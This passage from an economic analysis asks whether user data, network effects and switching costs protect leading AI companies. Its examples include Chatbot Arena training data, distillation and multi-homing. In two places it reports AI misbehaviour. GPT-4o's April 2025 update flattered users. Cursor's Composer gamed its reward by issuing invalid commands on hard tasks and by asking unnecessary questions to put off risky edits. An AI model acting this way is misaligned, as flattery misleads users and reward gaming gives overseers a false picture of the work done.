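| A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | To reward the kind of answer people liked | Few people vote, and some vote for agreement over accuracy |
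| A choice between two answers | To train a reward model | People may prefer the more confident answer to the correct one |
| A rephrased question | To treat the first answer as a failure | The person may have had a new idea |
| An abandoned conversation | To treat the last answer as a failure | People also leave when they have what they need |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such data enter post-training. The procedure is much the same as for the first ChatGPT, except that OpenAI scores the model's answers using several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like it. Before a launch, OpenAI also gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their votes and behaviour with those of people using the old one.

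Users' reactions are one of several inputs to training, and much of what people type is never used. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users keep their conversations out of training, and the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude customers' data unless the customer agrees. Feedback is also slow to reach the models, since OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year.

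### How quickly extra data lose their value

In *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright (2023) study when customer data protect a company from competitors. They distinguish *across-user learning*, in which a firm pools data from many customers, from *within-user learning*, in which it learns from one customer's repeated use. For example, OpenAI could use millions of reactions to make ChatGPT explain tax forms clearly, which would help even new users, whereas ChatGPT remembering that someone is a vegetarian would help only that person.

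Hagiu and Wright argue in Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021) that only across-user learning creates a network effect from data, because only it makes a product more attractive to new users as more people use it. Within-user learning can still give existing customers a reason to stay.

Even across-user learning may not protect a leader for long. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the advantage depends partly on the shape of the learning curve and on how much data the firms already have. If extra data soon lose their value, a follower needs only a moderate amount to get close. A common simplified formula for such a curve is

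error = c · n^(−b)

where *n* is the amount of data, *c* sets the starting level and *b* is how steeply errors fall. Ten times as much data cuts the error by about 21 percent if *b* is 0.1, and by about 68 percent if *b* is 0.5. The table uses an invented starting error of 20 percent.

| Amount of data | Error if b = 0.1 | Error if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 15.9% | 6.3% |
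| 100 | 12.6% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 0.6% |

Suppose the leader always has ten times the follower's data. When the follower has one unit, the leader's error is about 4 points lower on the flatter curve and 14 points lower on the steeper one. Once the follower has 100 units, the gap is 2.6 points on the flatter curve and 1.4 on the steeper one. The leader's advantage therefore starts out larger on the steeper curve but shrinks much faster. On the flatter curve, a follower with a tenth of the data could also match the leader through any other improvement that cut its errors by a fifth, such as a better training method.

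Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t* quotes an article in which Hagiu wrote that executives who expect customer data to drive out their competitors are "usually wrong".

### What Google's data would do for Bing

Web search has relied on a similar loop for much longer. A search engine can record which results people click on and use those clicks to rank results for later users. Competition authorities have argued that Google stays ahead partly because it handles far more searches than its rivals, while Google says that extra data soon stops helping.

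Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, measured the effect in Bing's records. They took a random sample of 43,991 search terms that had not appeared in those records for a year, then tracked over the next year whether people became more likely to click the top result as searches for the same term accumulated.

Allcott and colleagues counted only the changes in clicking that they could attribute to Bing putting a different result at the top. Simply comparing early and late searches would have been unreliable. For example, interest in a news story fades, so people who search for it later may click less even if the results have improved.

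More search data helped, but with diminishing returns. Each doubling of the number of searches raised the click rate by about the same small amount, so going from one million searches to two million would add no more than going from one thousand to two thousand. Allcott and colleagues estimate that with access to Google's data, people would click the top result in 24.8 percent of Bing searches, up from 23.5 percent.

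Allcott and colleagues then simulated how the American desktop market would respond if Google had to share these data. Google's share stayed at 88.9 percent, because Bing's results improved only slightly and people hardly reacted to changes in quality. In a separate field experiment with 2,354 internet users, they paid some Google users to switch to Bing and secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for part of that group. These people noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise, and is consistent with anything from no effect to a fall of nine points.

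More user data therefore did little to improve a model, and a better model attracted few additional users, so a company could gain almost nothing from a large data advantage.

Allcott and colleagues consider their estimates of the value of data more speculative than the rest of their study. They observed only new search terms and had to extrapolate to popular ones. More than a third of Bing searches are for terms that people enter fewer than 100 times a year, so data remain scarce for many searches and might be worth more there.

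Chat also differs from search because a language model can apply what it learns from one conversation to thousands of others, whereas the main estimate treats each search term separately. Allcott and colleagues found similar results when they allowed Bing to learn across terms, but Bing's ranking system is a poor guide to how well a language model generalises. Better generalisation could make each conversation more valuable, but it could also mean that a company needs far fewer of them.

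### Training on what people ask chatbots

More direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Companies with models on the site can obtain some of these questions and votes, which gives firms without a large audience of their own a source of user data.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained three versions of a small model from Cohere, a Canadian AI company. They kept the training procedure and the number of examples the same, varying only how many came from the Arena. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

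| Arena data in the training mix | Wins against Llama on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on questions from the Arena but did not raise its exam score. The returns diminished, with the first 30 percent of Arena data adding 19 points to the win rate and the next 40 percent adding 7. Part of the gain probably came from repeated questions. In a sample of questions Cohere received from the site, 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

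Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena and don't carry over to general ability. One multiple-choice exam is weak evidence for this, because nobody would expect practice at conversation to teach a model chemistry. The win rates come from an AI judge. The model also learned by imitating answers, so it may have benefited from good answers in the Arena data as much as from knowing what users ask. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about its rules.

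Even so, training a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on one group's conversations made it much better at pleasing that group. If OpenAI's data work the same way, they would make ChatGPT better at what its users ask for, but the improvement would barely show on a test of advanced mathematics.

The Arena also shows that a company can get feedback without having the most users. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the site's data and Google 19.2 percent, although ChatGPT had many more users than Gemini at the time. Eighty-three open-weight models shared only 29.7 percent.

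### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that gave users' votes more influence over ChatGPT. It completed the release on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, after finding that the new one was *sycophantic*, or too eager to please at the expense of good judgement. The new version praised users too much, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

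The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes vote for answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the votes, together with other changes in the update, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery under control. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

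OpenAI's tests with users didn't catch the problem, because the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

A larger audience would not have prevented this. More votes reduce random error, but they don't correct a preference that many voters share. Imagine that 55 percent of users prefer a flattering answer to a more accurate one. With a thousand votes, a company can estimate that figure to within about three percentage points, and with a million votes to within a tenth of a point. Either way, it learns to flatter. The error formula needs an extra term for this:

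error = B + c · n^(−b)

*B* is the error that remains no matter how much data the company collects. To reduce it, OpenAI needs a better kind of feedback, such as expert judgement or evidence of whether people were still satisfied a month later. A rival with a few thousand well-chosen testers could achieve a lower *B* than a company with a billion users.

The episode is still evidence that OpenAI learns from its users. Their votes changed GPT-4o's behaviour enough for ordinary people to notice, although the change was for the worse. Votes seem to be a powerful way to adjust a model's manner, which is different from increasing its capabilities.

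### Why programmers give better feedback

The best evidence that live use can improve a model comes from Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor. The editor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

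In their simplified example, Cursor wants the model to make a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. The model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25 percent. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15. The model therefore earns the most by staying silent when it is unlikely to be right. Cursor releases a new version, collects reactions to it, trains again and repeats the process every two hours or so. It needs fresh reactions each time because its training method works properly only on suggestions from the current version.

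After this training, Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, if they gave Tab the same number of opportunities. The improvement came almost entirely from leaving out bad suggestions. That makes the product much less annoying, but it isn't evidence that the model became better at writing code.

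Cursor later used the method on Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reported in March 2026 that they could train and release a new version every five hours. In Cursor's own comparison, the gains were modest but came from programmers doing real work, who kept 2.28 percent more of Composer's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

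Even training on programmers' reactions had flaws that Composer exploited. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. It also began asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor found and fixed both problems.

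Programming gives clearer feedback than conversation for three reasons. A programmer has to accept or reject a suggestion to continue, so Cursor gets feedback without asking for it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system, notes that this removes the need for a separate reward model. Cursor can also check later whether the edit is still there. And a computer can run the program to see whether it works, which it can't do for advice about a quarrel with a friend.

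Because programs can be run, companies also have less need for users. A company can set up thousands of practice tasks on its own computers and reward a model whenever the tests pass. Jackson and colleagues say this is the main way companies train coding models and it has worked very well. They turned to live use mainly because the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer.

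According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor also started with another company's model, which was open-source, and specialised it for the way people use Cursor. Live feedback improved the last part of training, after the other company had paid for pre-training.

### Companies with few users and strong models

Anthropic's capability records suggest that consumer data was not decisive. Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index in early 2024, when ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users and Claude had been open to the general public for less than a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then took the lead in June. DeepSeek is a more extreme case, because its R1 model came within three points of OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, before the company's phone app made it famous.

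OpenAI's longest lead doesn't fit the theory either. GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT, so data from ChatGPT's users could have contributed to the final stages of its training at most. OpenAI's lead was longest when it had the least user data, and became much shorter once it had collected several years' worth. Rivals' larger budgets and growing experience also explain that change, so it doesn't prove that the data were useless. But any advantage the data gave OpenAI was too small to stop rivals from shortening its lead.

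The index may miss some of the benefit of user data, because it measures how well models solve hard problems. ChatGPT's users could have taught OpenAI how to make answers clearer, friendlier or better suited to the question. GPT-6.2 is some evidence against this. OpenAI released it to more than a billion users after four years of conversations, and many complained that it misunderstood what they wanted.

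Someone who believes in the data loop could reply that Anthropic had fewer users but better data. Many of its customers are programmers, whose feedback is clearer. That would explain why Anthropic overtook OpenAI in software engineering while OpenAI led in mathematics.

The timing only partly fits the idea that user data improved Anthropic's models. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, almost a year after Claude 3 Opus caught up with GPT-4. Before Claude Code, most programmers used Claude through other companies' tools, such as Cursor's editor. Cursor, rather than Anthropic, could see whether programmers kept the code Claude wrote there, and it used what it learned to train a competitor to Anthropic's models.

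Contracts also limit which user data a company can train on. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers, whose data it doesn't use for training unless they agree. Anthropic can still learn from consumers who let it use their coding sessions, and from its own programmers, who use Claude for most of their work. It can also learn from customers' complaints without training on their data. If a hundred companies report that Claude loses track of large projects, for example, Anthropic can build practice tasks to address that problem.

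This last route may be the most important, and it depends more on having demanding customers than on having many. It would be hard to measure from outside, since only the companies can train the same model with and without what they have learned from users. If the reply is right, though, it supports Anthropic's case for a data advantage in programming but does little for OpenAI's case for a general one, because ChatGPT's head start brought in mostly people with everyday questions.

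### What rivals learn from a public product

A company that offers its model to the public also gives competitors a way to distil it, by collecting its answers and training their own models on them. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the leading American companies forbid competitors to distil theirs.

Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said they had concentrated on programming, reasoning and software tool use. It also said that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation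 attacks* (2026).

Anthropic's claims grew during the year, and by September it had named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Three American security agencies made similar allegations that month against Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength (Associated Press, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*,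 in the state-run Global Times, 2026).

If Anthropic's count is right, the 151 million exchanges equal less than an hour and a half of ChatGPT's traffic, at 2.5 billion prompts a day. The comparison is rough, because some of Claude's exchanges were probably much longer than an ordinary chat. But a laboratory would hardly go to this trouble unless it expected a modest number of carefully chosen answers from a strong model to be very useful. A distiller chooses the questions and gets mostly good answers, whereas ordinary conversations are repetitive and someone has to work out which answers were good.

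How much the rivals gained is much less clear. Anthropic counted exchanges but published no measure of how much they improved the rivals' models. It also has reasons to emphasise the effect, since it competes with these laboratories and supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models and therefore doesn't show that the limits have failed. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, lag the best closed ones by four to six months, which is consistent with either heavy distillation or skilled researchers working a few months behind.

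A model trained only by distillation, which means copying another model's answers, will tend to stay behind that model. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that China can "never get ahead" for this reason. But Chinese laboratories also train their models in other ways, and a laboratory that closes most of the gap cheaply through distillation can spend more of its budget on its own improvements.

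The leader's public product therefore adds to its lead through user data and reduces it through imitation. The imitation doesn't depend on popularity. According to Anthropic, the Chinese laboratories targeted Claude's most distinctive skills, although ChatGPT had many more users and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Anthropic has tightened its checks on new accounts and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training competitors without making them worse for customers. That will be difficult, because a correct answer with clear reasoning is valuable to customers and competitors alike.

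## What keeps users with one assistant

User data did little to put OpenAI's models ahead, but an early lead in users could still last if people found it hard to leave. People find it hard to leave a social network because their friends are on it, but this doesn't apply to chat assistants. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash gets the same answer whether or not their friends use it.

A *direct network effect* exists when each new user makes a product more useful to the others. Ten telephones allow 45 different pairs of people to talk, and a hundred allow 4,950. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a survey of chatbot users, cites earlier researchers who expected network effects to be minimal for large AI models. A ChatGPT user can try Claude alone, whereas moving a WhatsApp group to another service requires persuading every member to switch.

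An indirect network effect, which works through add-ons, is more plausible than a direct one. On smartphones, for example, a large audience attracts developers, and their apps attract a larger audience. OpenAI has tried to create both kinds of network effect.

### Attempts to build a network around ChatGPT

OpenAI's first large attempt to keep users was custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose. In January 2024 it opened a GPT Store where others could find them. Many GPTs are a weak reason to stay because they are little more than instructions with some files attached, and anyone can paste the same instructions into another assistant.

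OpenAI has added apps that run inside ChatGPT. OpenAI says Similarweb's app, for example, lets users compare the traffic of two websites without leaving the conversation. In *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, Moore (2026) counted 220 apps in ChatGPT's directory in late February 2026. Claude had about 160 connectors selected by Anthropic and about 50 built by its community. Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks developers may concentrate on the assistants with the most users. Their apps would then attract more users, who would attract more developers, as happened on phones.

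Her numbers give that idea only limited support. ChatGPT's website had about 18 times as many visits as Claude's in February, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*, yet the two assistants had almost the same number of add-ons. The audience seems to have affected which add-ons developers built. ChatGPT had more than 85 for travel, shopping, food, health and entertainment, while Claude had almost none. Only 41 were available on both, nearly all of them office tools such as Slack and Gmail. Someone who books flights through Expedia inside ChatGPT would lose that by moving to Claude, but could still book on Expedia's own website.

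Shared standards also weaken the flywheel. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. If a developer can build one connector for several assistants, the most popular assistant gains less from that connector. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes MCP as lowering switching costs, but notes that sign-in, model choice and user experience remain partly specific to each company.

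Group chats, in which several people share a conversation with ChatGPT, come closest to a direct network effect, because everyone in the chat needs ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced the feature in late 2025, and there is little public evidence of how many people use it. Most people already have group chats in other apps, so the network effect favours those apps over ChatGPT.

Sora was a more ambitious attempt. OpenAI released it as a separate app in September 2025, with a new version of its video model, and people could upload their own likeness and appear in each other's videos. According to Moore, it spent 20 days at the top of the American App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Downloads then fell as the app stopped spreading from friend to friend, and by early 2026 it was not on her list of the 50 leading mobile apps. About three million people still used it each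 day, some of them to make videos that they also published elsewhere. They valued Sora as a tool, which gives people a much weaker reason to stay with an app than having a network of friends there.

### What people lose by moving

Without strong network effects, OpenAI has to rely more on switching costs. These differ widely between a person with a free account and a company that has built software on a model. The sizes of the switching costs in this table are rough judgements, since hardly anyone has measured them directly.

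| Switching cost | What the customer loses | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and habit | The ease of opening a familiar app without thinking about it | Moderate, and probably the largest cost for most individuals |
| Saved chats | A searchable record of old answers | Small, because the old account can stay open |
| Memory | An assistant that already knows the user's circumstances | Small at first, larger after years of use |
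| Connected accounts | Working links to email, calendars and other services | Small for most people, moderate for those with many links |
| Subscriptions | The rest of a month's or a year's fee | Very small, and zero for free users |
| Company procurement | Time spent on contracts, security checks and training | Large for a first move, small once a second supplier has approval |
| Prompts and tests tuned to one model | Work spent learning how that model behaves | Moderate, or large for a product built around one model's features |

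Habit is hard to separate from satisfaction. Awan and colleagues found that people who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had switched from a competitor. They interpret this as anchoring on the first product, which is close to one of the old theories of why pioneers keep customers. But people who have already left one assistant may be harder to please. The survey also found no clear difference in average satisfaction among users of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

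Subscriptions keep very few people with one assistant. *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger*, an NDTV Profit article on a later edition of Moore's study, reports that only 4.5 percent of American consumers were paying for a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026. Everyone else can use two assistants at no extra charge.

Most of the switching costs in the table are small for individuals because they can use a second assistant without giving up the first. Someone who starts using Claude can keep their ChatGPT account and old chats, and go back whenever they need something. These costs therefore discourage people from deleting their ChatGPT accounts far more than from using ChatGPT less.

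### What holds companies

Switching assistants takes more work for companies than for individual users. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) treats switching costs as a first-mover advantage of the American AI companies and gives programming agents as an example. Before a firm can use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex on a large scale, someone has to configure it, decide which files it may change, and connect it to the system that tests every change to the firm's software. The firm would have to repeat much of this work to switch to a different agent.

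The same study cites an estimate that moving usage to cheaper open-weight models would save about $25 billion a year worldwide, and concludes that customers are paying for reliability, integration and not having to switch. This is probably partly right, but the price difference alone can't show how much of that sum comes from switching costs. Customers may have found closed models better in ways that benchmarks miss, or may not have looked at the alternatives. Some firms do switch when the saving is large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

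Businesses seem to rarely move completely from one provider to another. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11 percent of business teams changed model provider in a year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from a company they already used. It also reports that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, as Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. Spending can shift this much with little switching because companies often add a supplier and keep the old one.

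As with web visits, a company's share of spending can fall in a growing market even if it keeps every customer. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that businesses' spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Switching costs can therefore preserve existing customers' spending but do little for a company's share, because they don't tie new spending to that company.

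A less obvious obstacle to switching is the work of redoing prompts and tests. A company that uses a model to handle insurance claims may have spent months finding instructions that work, then collected thousands of old claims to check the answers. A different model will follow some of the instructions incorrectly, so the company has to test everything again. But it also has to do much of that testing when it moves to its current supplier's next model, which happens every few months. If it tests a rival's model at the same time, the extra work is less than the total work of switching.

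According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), dependence on one supplier is likely to be strongest where a product relies on a particular model's features, the amount of text it can read at once, or fine-tuning. The paper also describes growing use of software that sits between a company's programs and the models and can send each request to any of several suppliers. Installing this software is a one-time expense that makes later changes of supplier cheaper.

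### Taking a memory to another assistant

An assistant with memory is harder to replace because it doesn't start each conversation from nothing. It may keep notes about the user's job, family and tastes, or look up earlier chats. In 2026 Anthropic and Google both offered tools for importing this material into their own assistants. Anthropic released its tool shortly before or during a surge of new users in early March, according to Kara Lee's analysis for Sensor Tower, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026).

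These tools can work because most of what an assistant remembers is text. Claude or Gemini can use a note that someone is vegetarian, has two children and programs in Python as well as ChatGPT could. Old chats are text too, though a new assistant still has to find the relevant passage among thousands.

Users can't transfer everything in a text file. They have to give the new company permission to read their calendar or mailbox, even if the old assistant already had it. An add-on that exists only for ChatGPT won't work with another assistant. A written summary will also omit details that seemed unimportant, and it can't include anything the old company has inferred about the user but doesn't reveal. Users have also learned how to phrase requests for one assistant, and would have to relearn some of this for another.

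Import tools reduce the effort of switching to a new assistant but don't eliminate it. They matter most to people who have a long history with their current assistant, and ChatGPT has more of these users than any other assistant because it came first.

### Two arguments that lock-in will grow

Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, argues that an assistant's memory of its user will become the strongest form of lock-in so far. He calls the process "Network Effect 2.0", in which the assistant becomes more valuable to a person as it learns more about them, rather than as more people join. As its answers become more relevant, the user relies on it more and tells it more. Brcic thinks changing assistants would eventually feel like losing part of one's own mind.

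He expects the value to grow faster than the amount remembered, because an assistant can connect one memory with another. The idea comes from Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value rises with the number of possible pairs of users. A hundred memories form 4,950 pairs, but most of them are useless. For example, combining a person's shoe size with their favourite composer helps with almost nothing. The first few facts about someone's work and family probably help more than later ones.

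Brcic's process is an example of Hagiu and Wright's within-user learning. It isn't a network effect in the usual sense, because it doesn't attract new customers, but it could still help a pioneer, whose customers have the longest histories. Brcic supports the idea mainly with his own experience of preferring, for complex tasks, the assistant that had learned the most about him, and he leaves measurement to later research. He suggests a good test, timing how long a new assistant takes to serve someone as well as the old one did. A result as short as a week would mean that memory is a minor obstacle to switching.

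The second argument is about companies. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a *deployer*, a firm such as Cursor that builds a product on models made by others. In their mathematical model, the deployer adapts an established developer's model in the first period and learns its strengths and typical mistakes. This knowledge makes the same family of models cheaper to adapt in the second period, when a rival model also becomes available.

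A simplified version, which ignores the developers' fees, compares two costs:

cost of staying = A − L

cost of moving = B − S − φL

*A* and *B* are the costs of adapting each model without experience. *L* is what the deployer saves through its experience with the first model, and φ is the share of that experience still useful with the rival's model. *S* is what the deployer saves by reusing tools and information the first developer published. With the invented values A = B = 100, L = 30 and S = 20, the result depends on φ.

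| Share of experience that carries over | Cost of staying | Cost of moving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 80 | Stay |
| One third | 70 | 70 | No difference |
| One half | 70 | 65 | Move |

The established developer can influence both sides. Xu and colleagues find that when learning is weak, the developer's best strategy is to publish everything, charge a high fee and let the deployer leave later. When learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, which lowers *S* and makes it harder for the deployer to leave. When learning is very strong, it charges a low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains experience. The developer can then publish somewhat more again.

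This argument is more precise than Brcic's, and it explains why a company might sell access cheaply at first to keep customers later. But it only shows the conditions under which lock-in would happen. Xu and colleagues find that developers have more trouble keeping deployers whose experience carries over to other models, and how much carries over has to be measured. A programmer who has learned to divide a large task into small steps can do that with any model. Knowing that one model tends to fail to follow the last line of a long instruction is specific to that model, but it is useful only until the next version fixes the problem.

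### How many people use more than one assistant

If switching costs were high, few people would use several assistants at once, a practice economists call *multi-homing*. Estimates of how common it is depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they count.

Awan and colleagues found that 82.4 percent of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, and 52.9 percent had used three or more, counting any they had tried only once. They recruited people largely through online forums about AI, and 28 percent of those who gave an occupation were software developers, so the sample is a poor guide to the general public. In Apptopia's data, by contrast, more than 80 percent of users actively used only one chatbot and about 10 percent used two, according to Big Technology. Moore reports that about 20 percent of ChatGPT's weekly web users also used Gemini in the same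 week, a figure that covers only those two assistants.

Most people seem to use one assistant regularly, while enthusiasts use several and many others have tried a second. Using only one doesn't show that people are locked in, since they may just be content with it.

Some people choose different assistants for different purposes. A student, for example, could use Claude for an essay and ChatGPT to find a restaurant. Similarweb's *AI Platform Personas* reports that Claude's users are 25 times as likely as the average Google searcher to visit university websites, while ChatGPT's users stand out for their interest in restaurants and food delivery. Claude's users also write longer prompts, with a median of 17 words, compared with 13 for ChatGPT and 12 for Gemini.

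Software developers mix models more deliberately. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected daily usage figures from OpenRouter between January and April 2025 to see how usage changed when companies released new models. Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose quickly after its release, as use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell. Use of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models didn't visibly change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also rose quickly, again without an obvious drop in the use of rival models. Each of the four popular apps Fradkin examined used several companies' models.

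In Fradkin's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a service that makes switching very easy, even though Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and Gemini $1.25. Gemini also scored 72.9 percent on a programming test, while Claude scored 60.4 percent without extended reasoning. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test missed, that programming tools may have worked better with it, or that people may have trusted the brand. He had only a few weeks of data on Gemini, in a version that limited how much people could use it, so some customers may not have had time to switch.

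*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up study, added records from firms using Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. But most firms using several models put over 90 percent of their usage on one of them. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mostly experimenting.

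The result has two weaknesses as a measure of loyalty to a company. It overstates how many firms used several suppliers, because it counts models, and a firm that used two of OpenAI's models counted as multi-homing. It also misses some firms that did use several, because Azure didn't sell Anthropic's models during the study, and a firm that bought Claude through Amazon could look as if it used only OpenAI.

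A model could also lose its place even when users had concentrated on it. On OpenRouter, the ten most popular models at the end of the study had held only 20 percent of the market four months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter's data, treats customer retention as the best measure of how well a company can defend its position, because new models bring such large jumps in capability.

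More recent figures from the developer platform Vercel show how quickly work can move between models. Open-weight models' share of the text processed there rose from 13 percent in April 2026 to more than half in August, TechCentral.ie reported, although nearly two-thirds of the spending still went to Anthropic. Since Anthropic processed less than half of the text, its customers must have paid, on average, close to twice as much per word as customers of other models, and probably far more.

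The most likely explanation is that developers divided their work, sending simple, repetitive requests to cheap models and still paying Anthropic for requests where a mistake would be expensive. If so, Anthropic kept its revenue more because of the quality of its models than because leaving was difficult, since these customers could switch by changing a few lines of code. Vercel's customers are unusual in being able to switch so easily. A bank with a single approved supplier couldn't have moved half its text elsewhere in four months.

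### The Claude surge of early 2026

Most changes in market share are hard to interpret because products change at the same time as other factors. Early 2026 was closer to a natural experiment, because many Americans suddenly had a reason to change assistants that had little to do with which model was better. Anthropic advertised Claude during the Super Bowl in February, and at the end of the month it refused the US Department of War's terms for using its models. OpenAI then agreed to a deal that would effectively put ChatGPT in Claude's place on classified systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

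This is an imperfect experiment because Anthropic was also releasing new models and tools that winter. The effects of the advertising and the dispute are also hard to separate. Claude rose from 124th among American iPhone apps on 28 January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February, before the dispute peaked. It took first place on 28 February.

According to Lee's figures, US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose by 295 percent on 28 February compared with the day before, and its one-star reviews rose by 775 percent that day. Over the next few days, uninstalls averaged about three times their usual level. On 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time.

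But Lee gives no totals, so the number may still be small after a fourfold increase. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 percent that Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday, when they were only 2 percent lower than in the previous week. Some of that fall was probably the usual weekend decline. Lee also reports a 17 percent weekly drop in visits to ChatGPT's website, but the dates given are a Sunday and the previous Monday, when more people are at work. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily app users increased by 3 percent on the Monday after the deal.

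Claude's gains were proportionally much larger because it started from a much smaller base. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* reports Altman's claim in February that ChatGPT had as many users in Texas as Claude had in the whole United States. Claude's monthly American downloads rose by 6.75 million, from nearly 670,000 in January to 7.42 million in March. Big Technology reports that downloads of all AI apps together grew by 6.46 million over the same period, so downloads of the other apps fell by about 290,000 in total. Nearly all of Claude's increase therefore added to total downloads instead of replacing downloads of other apps.

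Website traffic shows a similar pattern, but with more sign of a loss for ChatGPT. This table uses daily averages instead of monthly totals because months differ in length. All the figures are based on Similarweb's estimates, though different publishers compiled them.

| Average visits per day, worldwide | February 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 191 million | 180 million | −11 million |
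| Claude | 10 million | about 31 million | about +20 million |

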